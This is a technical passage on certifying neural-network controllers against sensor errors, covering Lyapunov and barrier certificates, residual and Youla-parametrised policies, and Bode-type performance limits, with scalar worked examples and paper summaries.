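If the barrier function h starts at or above zero, it stays there, so the plant never leaves the safe set. The loss penalises states where h has the wrong sign or violates the inequality. A barrier function proves that the plant stays safe, but not that it reaches its target.

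### The plants that verifiers can handle

DITL, a 2023 method for discrete-time plants by Wu and others, verified a pole on a cart, which has four state variables. Yang and colleagues verified the quadrotor, which has six, in 1.1 hours. They also found that DITL's code had skipped part of the box of states for a six-variable aircraft model, and the corrected code failed to verify that model. An error in the verification code can therefore undermine a formal certificate.

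Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the verifier's bounds instead of individual counterexamples. Their program covers the box with smaller boxes, computes a bound for each, and splits the hard ones as training proceeds. This cut verification of the quadrotor from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and enlarged the certified region by a factor of 16. For a harder version with eight variables, verification fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region grew by a factor of 164. These factors measure volume, so they make the gains sound larger than they are. In eight dimensions, a region that grows equally in every direction needs to grow only 1.9 times in each for its volume to increase by a factor of 164.

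Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, study continuous-time plants. They train V to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of recovery, which lets them sample states on both sides of the edge. On the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1 percent of the training box, so random samples would almost always miss it. Their regions are 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, and their verifier is 40 to 10,000 times faster than the SMT solver dReal. The proof excludes a small set around the target, where V is not required to decrease.

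The number of state variables remains the main limit on verification. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests certificates on six plants with load disturbances, and notes that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with each added variable and can become intractable.

### How far V falls when the sensor is wrong

Suppose a verifier has proved that V falls by at least a fraction α per step when the readings are exact. Now let the sensor be wrong by up to ε. Three constants limit the damage:

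- L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant, so the action changes by at most L_π·ε.
- L_u is the most that the next state changes per unit of action, so the next state changes by at most L_u·L_π·ε.
- L_V is the most that V changes per unit of state, so V changes by at most L_V·L_u·L_π·ε.

With the sensor error included, the guarantee becomes

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − α)·V(x(t)) + L_V·L_u·L_π·ε.

Summing the geometric series as before gives, in the long run,

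V ≤ L_V·L_u·L_π·ε/α.

This level is the certificate's noise floor. In the scalar loop, V = |x| halves at each step, L_V and L_u are 1, and L_π is 0.7, so the floor is 1·1·0.7·ε/0.5 = 1.4ε, the exact bound found earlier. V = x² gives a looser bound for the same loop. It falls by 75 percent per step, but it gets steeper away from the target, so L_V is larger on larger regions. Applying the formula repeatedly to smaller and smaller regions gives a bound of 1.87ε on the state.

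The inequality holds only in the region where the verifier proved the decrease, V < c. From the edge of that region, V can be as high as (1 − α)·c + L_V·L_u·L_π·ε after one step, which is below c only if the noise floor is below c. If it is, the state stays in the region but returns to the noise floor instead of the target. If the floor is above c, an error can carry the state out of the region, where the certificate no longer applies. The regions of Yang and colleagues need a further check because they can extend to the sides of the box, where an error could push the state out of the box while V is still below c.

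The sluggish policy for the scalar plant with a limited actuator, u = −0.21·(x + d) cut off at ±1, shows how sensor error can void a certificate. With exact readings, V = |x| falls by 1 percent per step for all deviations up to 4.76, and a verifier would certify that region. With errors of up to ε, the noise floor is 0.21ε/0.01, or 21ε. For ε = 0.4 the floor is 8.4, well outside the region, and control of the plant is lost, as shown earlier.

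The formula can also reject a safe loop. The stronger policy, u = −1.2·(x + d) with the same cut-off, recovers from anywhere within 5 of the target under errors of up to 0.4, but the formula proves recovery only from within 2.6. This is because it combines the slowest fall of V, far from the target, with the policy's steepest slope, close to the target. A tighter approach would give the sensor error to the verifier as an extra variable and check every value up to ε, though each sensor would add one dimension to the search.

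Training for the largest region does not by itself lower the floor. A smaller α makes the decrease condition easier to verify, but halving α doubles the floor.

### Putting the estimator inside the proof

Few plants have a sensor for every state variable, so Yang and colleagues also trained an observer to estimate the unmeasured ones, with a neural network in place of the usual fixed correction gain. V then depends on the true state and the estimation error, so the proof covers the plant and the observer together. This doubles the number of variables, so the quadrotor problem has eight, made up of four states and four estimation errors.

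Yang and colleagues verified two such loops. The first was a pendulum whose controller reads only the angle and whose motor can apply at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. In the second, the quadrotor had to hold its height using six lidar beams with a range of 5 metres. They describe these as the first formally certified neural controllers of this kind.

The proof covers a wrong initial estimate, but it assumes that every later reading is exact. In the scalar plant, let an observer correct its estimate by g times the innovation, and let the controller apply −0.7 times the estimate. With exact readings, the loop is stable for every g between 0.2 and 2.2, whatever the initial estimate. With sensor errors of up to ε, the state can reach 1.96ε at g = 0.7 and 4.2ε at g = 0.3. A proof that assumes exact readings would hold for both observers. To include sensor errors,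 the engineer can apply the noise-floor formula to the state and the estimation error together, accounting for how both the observer and the policy respond to a false innovation.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Engineers often use a barrier function as a filter on another controller's actions. The filter passes an action through if it satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. Suppose the scalar plant must never go above 5. Take h = 5 − x and q = 0.5. The condition becomes

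u ≤ 2.5 − 0.7·x.

If the sensor reads ε too low and the original controller keeps pushing upward, the filter allows 0.7ε too much action at every step, and the state settles at 5 + 1.4ε. Requiring u ≤ 2.5 − 0.7·(y + ε), where y is the reading, accounts for the worst-case error and keeps the state from passing 5. When the sensor is right, this stricter filter stops the state at 5 − 1.4ε, so the plant loses some of its safe range.

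Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this idea to nonlinear plants in continuous time. They evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state and subtract a margin of

ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·|u|).

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant's own effect on h, the rate at which the condition allows h to fall, and the input's effect on h. The margin grows with the size of the input. If ε is so large that the input's effect on h might be zero or reversed, a larger input adds at least as much to the required margin as it adds to the rate of change of h. The plant must then be safe without the input. Freeman's plant poses the same difficulty, since a small sensor error can make it unclear which way to push. A barrier function that is valid for exact states may therefore fail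 the robust condition.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must keep its pitch within limits. They wrote the barrier functions by hand. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, an ordinary barrier filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. In a second test, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch, and the outcome was the same. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, just over the 0.2 that the filter assumed, so the theorem does not cover that run. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of sampled states, which can miss steeper places between grid points.

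In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues applied the method to a physical Segway with an onboard stereo camera. Measurement error still gets less attention than disturbances on the plant. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most robust barrier conditions assume the true state is available, and proposes a new one for estimated states. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) applies learning to the same problem.

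### Certificates checked on samples

Formal verification requires the system's equations, but a certificate learned only from recorded runs can still hold with high probability. In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) train a certificate V on trajectories from random starting states and bound the chance that it fails on a new trajectory from the same distribution. The bound is roughly proportional to k/n, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of trajectories. They prove that under suitable stability conditions, a certificate that also withstands an adversary needs about as many trajectories as an ordinary one.

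They tested this on a damped pendulum with 1,000 trajectories. They trained an ordinary V on undisturbed motion and a robust V on motion disturbed by an adversary, then tried both on four kinds of altered motion. At the rate of decrease used in training, the ordinary V certified none of the altered trajectories and the robust V certified all of them. One alteration only made the pendulum 10 percent heavier and longer. Such a pendulum still comes to rest, so the ordinary V had failed to certify a stable system.

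The adversary in this experiment applies a force to the plant that grows in proportion to the state. A sensor error affects the plant through the policy, so the theory can treat it as a disturbance of at most L_u·L_π·ε. But a constant sensor offset doesn't shrink near the target as this adversary's force does, so it would need the theory's other type of adversary, whose force has a fixed limit.

*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) uses samples to give a deterministic guarantee of incremental ISS. This property requires that the distance between two runs of the same system eventually depend only on the difference between their inputs. If the input is the sensor error and one run stays at the target with a perfect sensor, this reduces to ordinary ISS. The method checks the conditions on the Lyapunov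 function V at sampled points, then uses Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the points between them. The conditions must hold at every sample with a margin of at least a constant times the sample spacing.

This leaves no margin when the two runs are in the same state, where V and its upper and lower limits are all zero. A check of this kind therefore has to leave out pairs of states that are very close together. The number of combinations to check also rises steeply with the number of state variables, because each combination includes a pair of states and a pair of inputs. With 100 sampled values per state variable and 10 sampled inputs, one state variable gives a million combinations and two give ten billion. Basu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a scalar system and a DC motor. They analyse an existing system and do not train a controller.

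Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, deal with measurement noise directly. They train a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, to imitate a slow but capable controller and its state estimator. During training they also learn a simple quadratic V, with a decrease condition that spans two steps:

τ·V(t+2) + V(t+1) − (1 + τ)·V(t) ≤ −S(t),

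where S is positive away from the target. V may rise for one step if it falls enough on the next. With the learned value τ = 0.81, V can go from 10 to 12 if it then drops below about 7.5. Xie and colleagues prove that if this inequality holds up to a term that depends on the noise, plus a constant, the loop has practical ISS, which allows a fixed remainder in the bound.

The plant is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The controller reads only the concentration, with random errors of up to 0.04 against a target of 3.5. The network takes 0.06 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 193 milliseconds for the original controller. In a separate test, the original controller planned only one step ahead. From 2,000 random starts, the network trained with V reached the target in 101 cases where both the original controller and a pure imitation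 of it failed.

To check the inequality, they simulated 150,000 runs of 40 hours each and found no violation. With 99.9999 percent confidence, the probability of a violation in a new run is at most 1 in 10,000, provided the new run has the same kind of random noise. The probability that such noise would stay above 0.03 for a whole run is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁷, so the test provides almost no evidence about a sensor with a constant offset.

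| Certificate | Uncertainty it covers | How it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, with observer | Wrong initial estimate, exact readings | Formal verifier over a region |
| Dean and colleagues | Estimation error up to a stated size | Theorem, with constants estimated from samples |
| Zhang, Tu and colleagues | Disturbances on the plant | High probability over starting states |
| Basu and colleagues | Any external input in a stated set | Certain if the Lipschitz constants are correct |
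| Xie and colleagues | Random bounded sensor noise | High probability over simulated runs |

### The objection that every certificate needs a model

Engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they lack good equations for the plant, but these certificates seem to require such equations. One reply is that training in a simulator already supplies a model, so only the simulator's error needs to be bounded. That bound may have to be tight, because model error reduces α and raises the noise floor. For the sluggish policy, whose α is 0.01, the decrease disappears entirely if the true value is 1.21 instead of 1.2.

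*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) instead calculates the change in V from recorded data, without the plant's equations. For an iron ball levitated by a magnet, the solver dReal confirmed that V decreases throughout a region of the three-variable state space. The controller acts on the true state, so the analysis still has to add the noise floor.

Data-based methods replace the model with other assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply the plant can respond between samples. Basu and colleagues let the engineer estimate that limit from data too. Like the grid estimates of Dean and colleagues, this estimate can be too low, so it needs a safety factor. The engineer can't determine from the samples alone how large that factor should be.

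## Learning around a robust baseline controller

Many plants already run under a conventional controller with a proven bound. Residual reinforcement learning keeps that controller, called the baseline, and trains a neural network to add a correction, called the residual policy, to its output. The network might improve everyday performance while the baseline keeps the plant safe, but both read the same faulty sensors, and the correction can weaken or destroy the baseline's bound.

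### Adding a learned correction

Silver and colleagues set out the method in *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), and Johannink and colleagues developed it for robots at about the same time. The action is π(s) + f(s), where π is the baseline controller and f is the network. Because π is fixed, the training program can treat it as part of the plant. When the network outputs a, the original plant receives π(s) + a, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train f.

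For the scalar loop with baseline gain 0.7 and residual r(t), this gives

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.7·d(t) + r(t).

The network now controls a plant that returns to its target by itself, and if it outputs zero, the baseline's bound of 1.4ε holds.

Training can easily move the network's output away from zero. If the reward penalises squared deviations and the sensor errors in training are random, the network would learn r = 0.33·(x + d). This lowers the total gain to 0.37, the best value against random errors, but raises the worst case to 2.2ε. A residual of 0.5·(x + d) would lower the total gain to 0.2, and there would be no finite bound.

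Much residual learning has aims other than preserving a proven bound. *SPARR* (2026) starts with a part-assembly policy built in simulation and trains a residual policy on real robots to correct it. The residual policy receives real-world observations and the base policy's action. Each training update draws half of its data from a store of successful runs, and new runs are added to the store if they finish faster than the median. A base policy built in simulation normally has no proven bound.

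### Limiting the residual's output or its slope

The simplest protection is to clip the residual's output. If its magnitude never exceeds 0.1, the worst it can do is push steadily in the harmful direction, which adds 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to the long-run deviation. The state is eventually at most 1.4ε + 0.2 from its target, whatever the network has learned and whatever readings it receives. The network can be any size and does not need to be analysed. However, the 0.2 remains even when the sensor is perfect, since the network could hold the plant off target by that amount.

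When the actuator is limited too, it matters where the cut-off is applied. Suppose the actuator can push by at most 1, so recovery is possible from any deviation below 5. If the engineer reserves 0.9 for the baseline and 0.1 for the residual, a badly trained residual can reduce the net push to 0.8, and recovery is certain only from deviations below 4. Adding the two signals before cutting off the sum avoids this loss, because the baseline's command at deviations between 4 and 5 is far above 1.

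A second protection limits the residual's Lipschitz constant to ℓ and requires zero output for a zero reading. Then |r| ≤ ℓ·(|x| + ε), and

|x(t+1)| ≤ (0.5 + ℓ)·|x(t)| + (0.7 + ℓ)·ε.

The small-gain condition is ℓ < 0.5, and the long-run bound is

(1.4 + 2ℓ)/(1 − 2ℓ)·ε.

At ℓ = 0.2 this bound is 3ε, more than twice the baseline's. The slope limit also guarantees that the state returns exactly to its target when the sensor is perfect, which the output limit did not. The slope limit gives the smaller bound for errors below 0.125, the output limit of 0.1 gives the smaller bound for larger errors, and an engineer can impose both.

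Part of the increase from 1.4ε to 3ε comes from conservatism in the small-gain calculation. The worst linear residual with ℓ = 0.2 lowers the total gain to 0.5, so the state can reach 0.5ε/0.3, or about 1.67ε, and no memoryless residual within the limit does worse. To drive the state upward through the baseline, an attacker has to make the sensor read low, but a low reading also shrinks the residual's upward push. The small-gain calculation leaves out this link, so it allows the error to have opposite signs in the baseline and the residual at the same time.

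A residual with memory can let the state come close to 3ε. Suppose the residual always outputs 0.2 times the largest absolute reading it has received so far. When the state peaks, the attacker makes the sensor read ε too high for one step, which permanently raises the residual's output, and then goes back to making the sensor read ε too low. Each repetition moves the state nearer to 3ε. So the bound is loose for a feedforward network but tight for a recurrent one.

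### Projecting actions onto a stabilising set

Instead of limiting the correction in advance, a designer can check every action as it comes. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, consider plants of the form

ẋ = A·x + B·u + G·w, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖C·x + D·u‖.

The disturbance w covers outside forces and errors in the model. The method has three steps.

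1. Solve a semidefinite program for a linear controller u = K·x and a Lyapunov function V = x′Px that falls at a fixed rate under every permitted w.
2. At each state x, work out the set of all actions for which V still falls at that rate under the worst w. The action K·x always belongs to this set, so the set is never empty.
3. Add a neural network's output to K·x. If the sum lies outside the set, replace it with the nearest action inside.

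The network is a residual policy followed by a filter that projects its actions onto the permitted set. If the limit on w doesn't depend on u, the permitted actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the projection has a simple formula. The network is trained through the projection, so it learns to account for it. The loop is provably stable throughout training.

Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated plants. The table gives the average cost over 50 episodes, first under ordinary conditions and then under a disturbance chosen to maximise the cost. PPO is the same network without the projection, and robust LQR is the linear controller K.

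| Plant | PPO, ordinary | PPO, worst | Robust LQR, ordinary | Robust LQR, worst | Projected PPO, ordinary | Projected PPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random plant, limit on w independent of u | 21 | unstable | 253 | 1,009 | 33 | 2,321 |
| Random plant, limit on w depends on u | 82 | unstable | 199 | 1,900 | 80 | 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 | 172.1 | 10.2 | 42.2 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 7.7 | 137.6 | 13.8 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
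| Microgrid | 0.61 | unstable | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 8.91 |

The projected policy beats the linear controller under ordinary conditions on all five plants and never goes unstable. But its worst-case cost is higher than the linear controller's on the first random plant and on the microgrid, where it is nine times higher. The proof guarantees stability and the rate at which V falls, but it does not bound the quadratic cost in the table.

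The proof covers disturbances on the plant and assumes that the filter receives the true state. A constant sensor offset also doesn't fit the stated limit on w, which shrinks to zero when x and u are zero. A discrete version for the scalar plant shows how much a sensor error can matter. Require the deviation to fall by at least 10 percent per step, so that any action between −0.3·x and −2.1·x is allowed. If the filter works from the reading x + d, it permits the policy u = −2.1·(x + d), and the loop becomes

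x(t+1) = −0.9·x(t) − 2.1·d(t).

A sensor error of size ε that flips its sign at every step drives the state to 21ε, fifteen times the baseline's bound. Requiring the baseline's rate of decrease, 50 percent per step, narrows the actions to between −0.7 and −1.7 times the reading and reduces the worst case to 3.4ε. The projected loop has a finite bound in both cases, but the engineer has to calculate it separately.

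### Feeding the network only the prediction mismatch

A residual policy can destabilise the loop because its output affects the plant, and the sensors feed that effect back to the network. The Youla construction, which dates from the 1970s, removes this feedback path. It originally described all linear controllers that stabilise a linear plant, and modern versions replace the linear part with a neural network.

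For the scalar loop, the controller runs a copy of the baseline-controlled plant, with a perfect sensor, alongside the real one:

p(t+1) = 0.5·p(t) + r(t).

The network receives only the innovation, here x + d − p. Subtracting the copy from the true loop gives the prediction error e = x − p, which obeys

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) − 0.7·d(t).

The network's output r cancels because the real plant and the copy respond to it in the same way, so the innovation depends only on the sensor errors and stays within 2.4ε in the long run. If the network's largest output is at most g times its largest input, the state is eventually within (1.4 + 4.8g)·ε of its target, which is finite for every g. At g = 0.5 this bound is 3.8ε, whereas a residual policy that reads the sensor directly has no guarantee at that gain. The engineer only has to ensure that the network is stable by itself, though a small bound still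 requires a small g.

For linear plants, the construction also includes every stabilising controller. A network that changes the scalar loop's total gain from 0.7 to k needs an internal memory that keeps a fraction 1.2 − k of its contents at each step. The network is therefore stable exactly when the new loop is, so searching over stable networks covers all the stabilising gains and no others.

If the sensor is perfect, the copy starts in the right state and no load disturbance acts on the plant, the innovation is zero and the network receives no signal. The network can therefore improve the response to sensor errors, load disturbances and unknown starting states. To improve how the plant follows a changing target, it must also receive the target as an input.

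If the model is imperfect, the network's corrections partly feed back into the innovation. For example, if the true plant has a = 1.3 and the model uses 1.2, a correction of 100 units moves the state by up to 250 units but the innovation by only 50. The small-gain condition then allows the network a gain of up to 2, compared with 0.4 for a residual policy that reads the sensor directly.

### Neural versions for nonlinear plants

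Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, extend the idea to nonlinear plants with noise on the measurements and inputs. They add a stable network's output to that of a baseline controller. The network's input is the difference between the actual measurements and those from a simulation driven by the controller's own commands. They prove that the loop stays stable for any stable network and that, if the baseline controller is itself stable, this form includes every stabilising controller.

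Their proof therefore covers sensor errors, within limits. The theorem requires the plant to respond with finite gain to changes in its input. A linear plant must therefore be stable without control, which rules out the scalar plant with a = 1.2. The simulation runs without correction from measurements, so for this plant any initial error in it would grow by 20% per step. Treating the plant and its baseline controller as one stable plant, as in the scalar example above, avoids the problem. A second limit is that the networks used in the experiments guarantee stability only for disturbances of finite energy, which excludes a permanent sensor error.

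If the model error has gain γ, the loop remains stable when the network's gain is below 1/γ. Engineers often don't know γ, so Galimberti and colleagues suggest lowering the network's gain until the loop is stable. This is a reasonable way to tune a controller, but stable behavior in trials doesn't prove that the loop is stable.

The method was tested on two simulated robots that must pass through a narrow corridor or visit three points in a set order. A simple baseline controller brings each robot to its target but lets them collide. After training over 100 time steps, the robots avoided collisions and still reached their targets. The only disturbance in the corridor test was variation in the starting positions. The theorem guarantees that the robots settle at their targets, but not that they avoid each other, because collisions appear only as a penalty in the training cost.

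*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an observer that updates its estimate from measurements, which suits unstable plants. Its network is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which has internal memory and is built to guarantee two properties for any weights: contraction, meaning that two runs with the same input converge, and a finite gain from inputs to outputs. The whole loop has both properties if the plant is linear, or if it is nonlinear and the controller measures the full state exactly.

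With a nonlinear plant and incomplete or noisy readings, the guarantee weakens. Barbara and colleagues give the example

x(t+1) = 0.5·|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t),

with an exact model as the observer and a simple, steep function as the network. Under a constant disturbance w = 2, runs from different starting states settle into different trajectories. The absolute value prevents the network's output from cancelling in the prediction error, so the network again influences its own input. But that influence is bounded. In this example the prediction error is at most half its previous size plus 2, so it stays within 4 in the long run, however steep the network is. Their general theorem says that two runs end up within a tube whose width is proportional to the largest disturbance. The disturbance includes measurement noise, and the bound uses its peak size, so a constant sensor offset is covered.

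The theorem requires an exact plant model, a contracting observer, and a baseline controller that already responds to sensor errors with finite gain. It preserves the baseline's tolerance to these errors, which the engineer must obtain by other means. For a plant like Freeman's, where no continuous memoryless feedback tolerates even small sensor errors, most of the design effort goes into finding such a baseline.

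### Testing residual policies against Youla policies

Barbara and colleagues used three test problems, including Doyle's plant, on which the controller with the best average cost has almost no stability margin. Starting from a cautious baseline controller, they trained two kinds of policy on 100-second runs. A residual policy read the sensor directly, and a Youla policy read the innovation. The Youla policies converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. The residual policies never came close, and some that seemed stable over the 100 seconds became unstable in longer tests.

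Stability by design doesn't protect this plant from sensor errors. The test measured average cost under random noise. The optimal controller calculated earlier, for milder weights, turned a constant offset of ε into a deviation of about 1,135ε, and a policy with nearly the optimal cost may be almost as sensitive.

In a second problem, a policy had to balance a pole on a cart without knowing the pole's mass, which could be between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The residual policy without a stability guarantee did well for most masses but became unstable for light poles in long runs. To guarantee stability, Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain theorem to limit the gain of both the residual and Youla policies. With this guarantee, the Youla policy came very close to the performance of a time-invariant LQG controller designed with the true mass, but the residual policy performed far worse.

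The permitted gains explain the difference. After accounting for the filters in front of the networks, the Youla policy could have about 230 times the gain of the residual policy at every frequency. A correction moves the pole a great deal and so changes the readings, but it hardly changes the innovation, because the observer has already accounted for most of the effect.

In the third problem, the benefit was different: the policy preserved stability. The cost function penalized only control effort, so doing nothing would minimize it but leave the plant unstable. The Youla policy reduced its effort while keeping the plant stable. All three problems were simulated with random noise, so the results don't show the effect of a worst-case sensor error.

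### A blimp with an H-infinity baseline

Zuo, Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Autonomous Blimp Control via H∞ Robust Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning*, put a price on the baseline's caution. They mix the two commands instead of adding them:

action = (1 − q)·a + q·u,

where a is the learned command, u is the command of an H-infinity controller, and q is the baseline's share. They drew q at random during training and then fixed it for testing. The simulated blimp had to follow a rising coil of waypoints in different winds and with different buoyancy. For comparison, they trained another policy around a conventional PID controller, which reacts to the present error, its running total and its rate of change.

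| Baseline's share q | Time to finish | Mean distance from waypoint | Energy use | Failures out of 9, H-infinity baseline | Failures out of 9, PID baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,646 | 36.0 | 0.86 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2,484 | 36.1 | 0.67 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3,456 | 37.1 | 0.51 | 0 | 4 |

The time, distance and energy figures are for the H-infinity baseline. Flying on the baseline alone took 39 percent longer than giving the baseline and the learned policy equal shares of control, but used 24 percent less energy. Removing the baseline made the blimp slower and less energy-efficient than with equal shares, so the baseline contributed to performance as well as safety. In a simpler simulation of a robot turtle, the learned policy did best with no baseline, taking 16 percent less time and 29 percent less effort than the H-infinity controller alone.

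The choice of baseline controller mattered more than its share of the control. The policy trained around the H-infinity controller never failed, even when it flew without that controller. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the PID controller became unstable under the learner's exploratory commands, which disrupted training. They also found that training without wind gave better results than training with it.

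Unlike adding a learned command to the baseline's, mixing the two reduces the baseline's gain. In the scalar loop, giving the baseline a share of 0.3 reduces its gain from 0.7 to 0.21. If the learned command is zero, a sensor error of ε can then move the state by 21ε, and if the share is below about 0.29, the state diverges. The learned policy has to supply the missing stabilisation, and nobody has proved that it does.

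Zuo and colleagues derive a lower limit on q, the baseline's share of the mixed command, by treating the learned command as a disturbance at the plant's input. For the blimp, the limit comes out at zero even when the learned command a is always the opposite of the baseline's command u. That can't be right, because the mixed command is then (2q − 1)·u, which pushes the wrong way whenever q is below one half. The calculation uses the controller's tolerance at a single high frequency, which is 33 times the size of its own command. For slow signals, the same design parameters give a tolerance of only about 0.7 times the command, and the limit on q becomes 0.65. The average q in their training was 0.3, well below this limit.

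The limit also covers only the learned command, not sensor errors. The H-infinity design allows for disturbances in the measured output, and the training added noise to the observations, but the reported tests varied only wind and buoyancy.

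## Limits that bind every controller, designed or learned

In the scalar loop, no choice of the controller gain k brings the closed-loop gain below 1.2. That calculation covered only controllers that multiply the latest reading by a fixed number, but on this plant a neural network with memory can't do better either.

### A floor of 1.2ε

On the plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), true states of +ε and −ε can both produce a sensor reading of zero. The controller applies the same action u in both cases, so the next state is either 1.2ε + u or −1.2ε + u. These are 2.4ε apart, so at least one of them is 1.2ε or more from the target. The controller with k = 1.2 achieves this lower bound because it gives x(t+1) = −1.2·d(t). If a load disturbance of up to W also acts on the plant, the bound rises to 1.2ε + W, and the same controller achieves it.

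Using past readings does not lower the floor. At best, they tell the controller that the state lies in some interval. If the interval is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can report its midpoint, which is consistent with every state in it. The reading then adds no information, and the interval grows by a fifth at the next step. If the interval is wider than 2ε, the attacker can choose a reading that leaves an interval of 2ε, which then grows to 2.4ε. Any initial uncertainty about the state, however small, therefore leads to the floor. Randomising the action does not lower the floor either. Whatever the distribution of u, the average sizes of the two possible next states add up to at least 2.4ε, so one of the averages is at least 1.2ε.

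The floor persists because the plant is unstable. If a were 0.8, the plant would be stable, the interval would shrink by a fifth at every step, and even a controller that ignored its sensor would end up at the target.

Cameras create the same ambiguity. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) treats the camera and the network that interprets its images as a black box that may give two different states the same estimate. When it does, no later processing can recover the true state.

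### Real changes, false readings and Bode's integral

For controllers that are linear and do not change over time, the limits can be worked out frequency by frequency. Suppose the temperature at the thermometer really shifts by v, and the controller responds. The sensitivity S is the fraction of the shift that remains. Now suppose the temperature has not changed but the thermometer reads v too high. The complementary sensitivity T is the size of the error that the controller causes, as a fraction of v. The controller can't tell the two cases apart, so it makes the same correction in both, and

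S + T = 1.

If P is the plant's frequency response and C the controller's, then S = 1/(1 + PC) and T = PC/(1 + PC). For the scalar loop,

S = (z − 1.2)/(z − 1.2 + k), T = k/(z − 1.2 + k), with z = e^(jω).

The H-infinity norm from sensor error to state is the peak of |T| over all frequencies. A loop that completely removes constant disturbances has S = 0 at zero frequency, so T = 1 there. With integral action, a constant sensor offset of ε therefore leaves the state off target by exactly ε.

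Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s that feedback can't make S small everywhere. For a stable sampled loop in which a reading affects the plant one step later at the earliest, the law is

(1/2π)·∫ ln|S(e^(jω))| dω = Σ ln|pᵢ|,

where the integral runs from −π to π and the sum covers the plant's unstable poles. A pole is a factor by which some deviation multiplies at each step without control, and it is unstable if its size is above 1. The scalar plant has one pole, 1.2, so the average of ln|S| is ln 1.2, about 0.18, for every stabilising k.

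With k = 0.7, |S| is 0.4 at zero frequency and 1.47 at the highest frequency, where the signal changes sign at every step. With k = 1.2, these values become 0.2 and 2.2, so the second controller is better against slow changes and worse against fast ones. A more elaborate linear controller could shape the curve differently, but the geometric mean of |S| over all frequencies would stay the same. Holding |S| at 0.1 over the lowest quarter of the frequencies would require a geometric mean of about 2.7 over the rest, and holding it at 0.1 over the lowest half would require about 14 over the upper half.

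Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, review the continuous-time law, known as the waterbed effect because lowering the sensitivity curve at some frequencies raises it at others. In continuous time, a controller could in principle spread the amplification thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies, but they note that this needs excessive bandwidth. They also show that if the loop's gain falls off slowly at high frequency, making the closed loop faster than the plant lowers the sensitivity integral. A sampled loop with a one-step delay allows neither, because its frequency range is finite and the delay fixes the integral.

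The control engineer Gunter Stein called the law "conservation of sensitivity dirt" because a designer can move the dirt around but not remove it. In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, he warned that unstable plants are measurably harder to control, and that their loops are stable only locally because real actuators have limits, as in the scalar plant with an actuator limited to ±1.

### Unstable poles and hidden motion

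The unstable pole also sets a lower bound on the peak of |T|. At z = 1.2 the plant's response is infinite, so T = 1 there for every stabilising linear controller. In a stable loop, z·T(z) is finite everywhere outside the unit circle, so by the maximum modulus principle its magnitude is largest on the circle itself. The peak of |T| is therefore at least 1.2 × 1 = 1.2, which equals the lower bound on the state. Each extra step of sensor delay multiplies this bound by 1.2.

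The floor is higher if the plant can move in a way that the sensor doesn't show. A plant has an unstable zero q if an input that grows by a factor q at each step can leave the measured output at zero. With one unstable pole p and one unstable zero q, the bound is

peak of |T| ≥ |(p·q − 1)/(p − q)|.

Xu and colleagues prove the bound in a similar way. T is 1 at the pole and 0 at the zero, and a function that changes that much between two nearby points must be large somewhere on the circle. The closer the pole is to the zero, the higher the lower bound on T's peak.

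They designed their balancing task around this bound. The controller gets the position of one point on the pole, and everything above that point is hidden. If the cart moves so that the visible point stays still, the hidden part can topple without changing the reading. The shorter the hidden part, the faster it topples and the farther the system's zero is from its unstable pole.

For the simulated cart and pole, p is about 1.066. With the top tenth hidden, q is about 1.198 and the floor on |T| is 2.1. The table shows the floor alongside the average survival time in steps, out of 500.

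| Part of pole hidden | Floor on peak of \|T\| | Reinforcement learning, exact position | H-infinity, exact position | Reinforcement learning, colour images | H-infinity, colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 500 | 380 | 420 | 361 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 500 | 296 | 252 | 229 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 500 | 127 | 125 | 24 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 89 | 14 | 81 | 6 |

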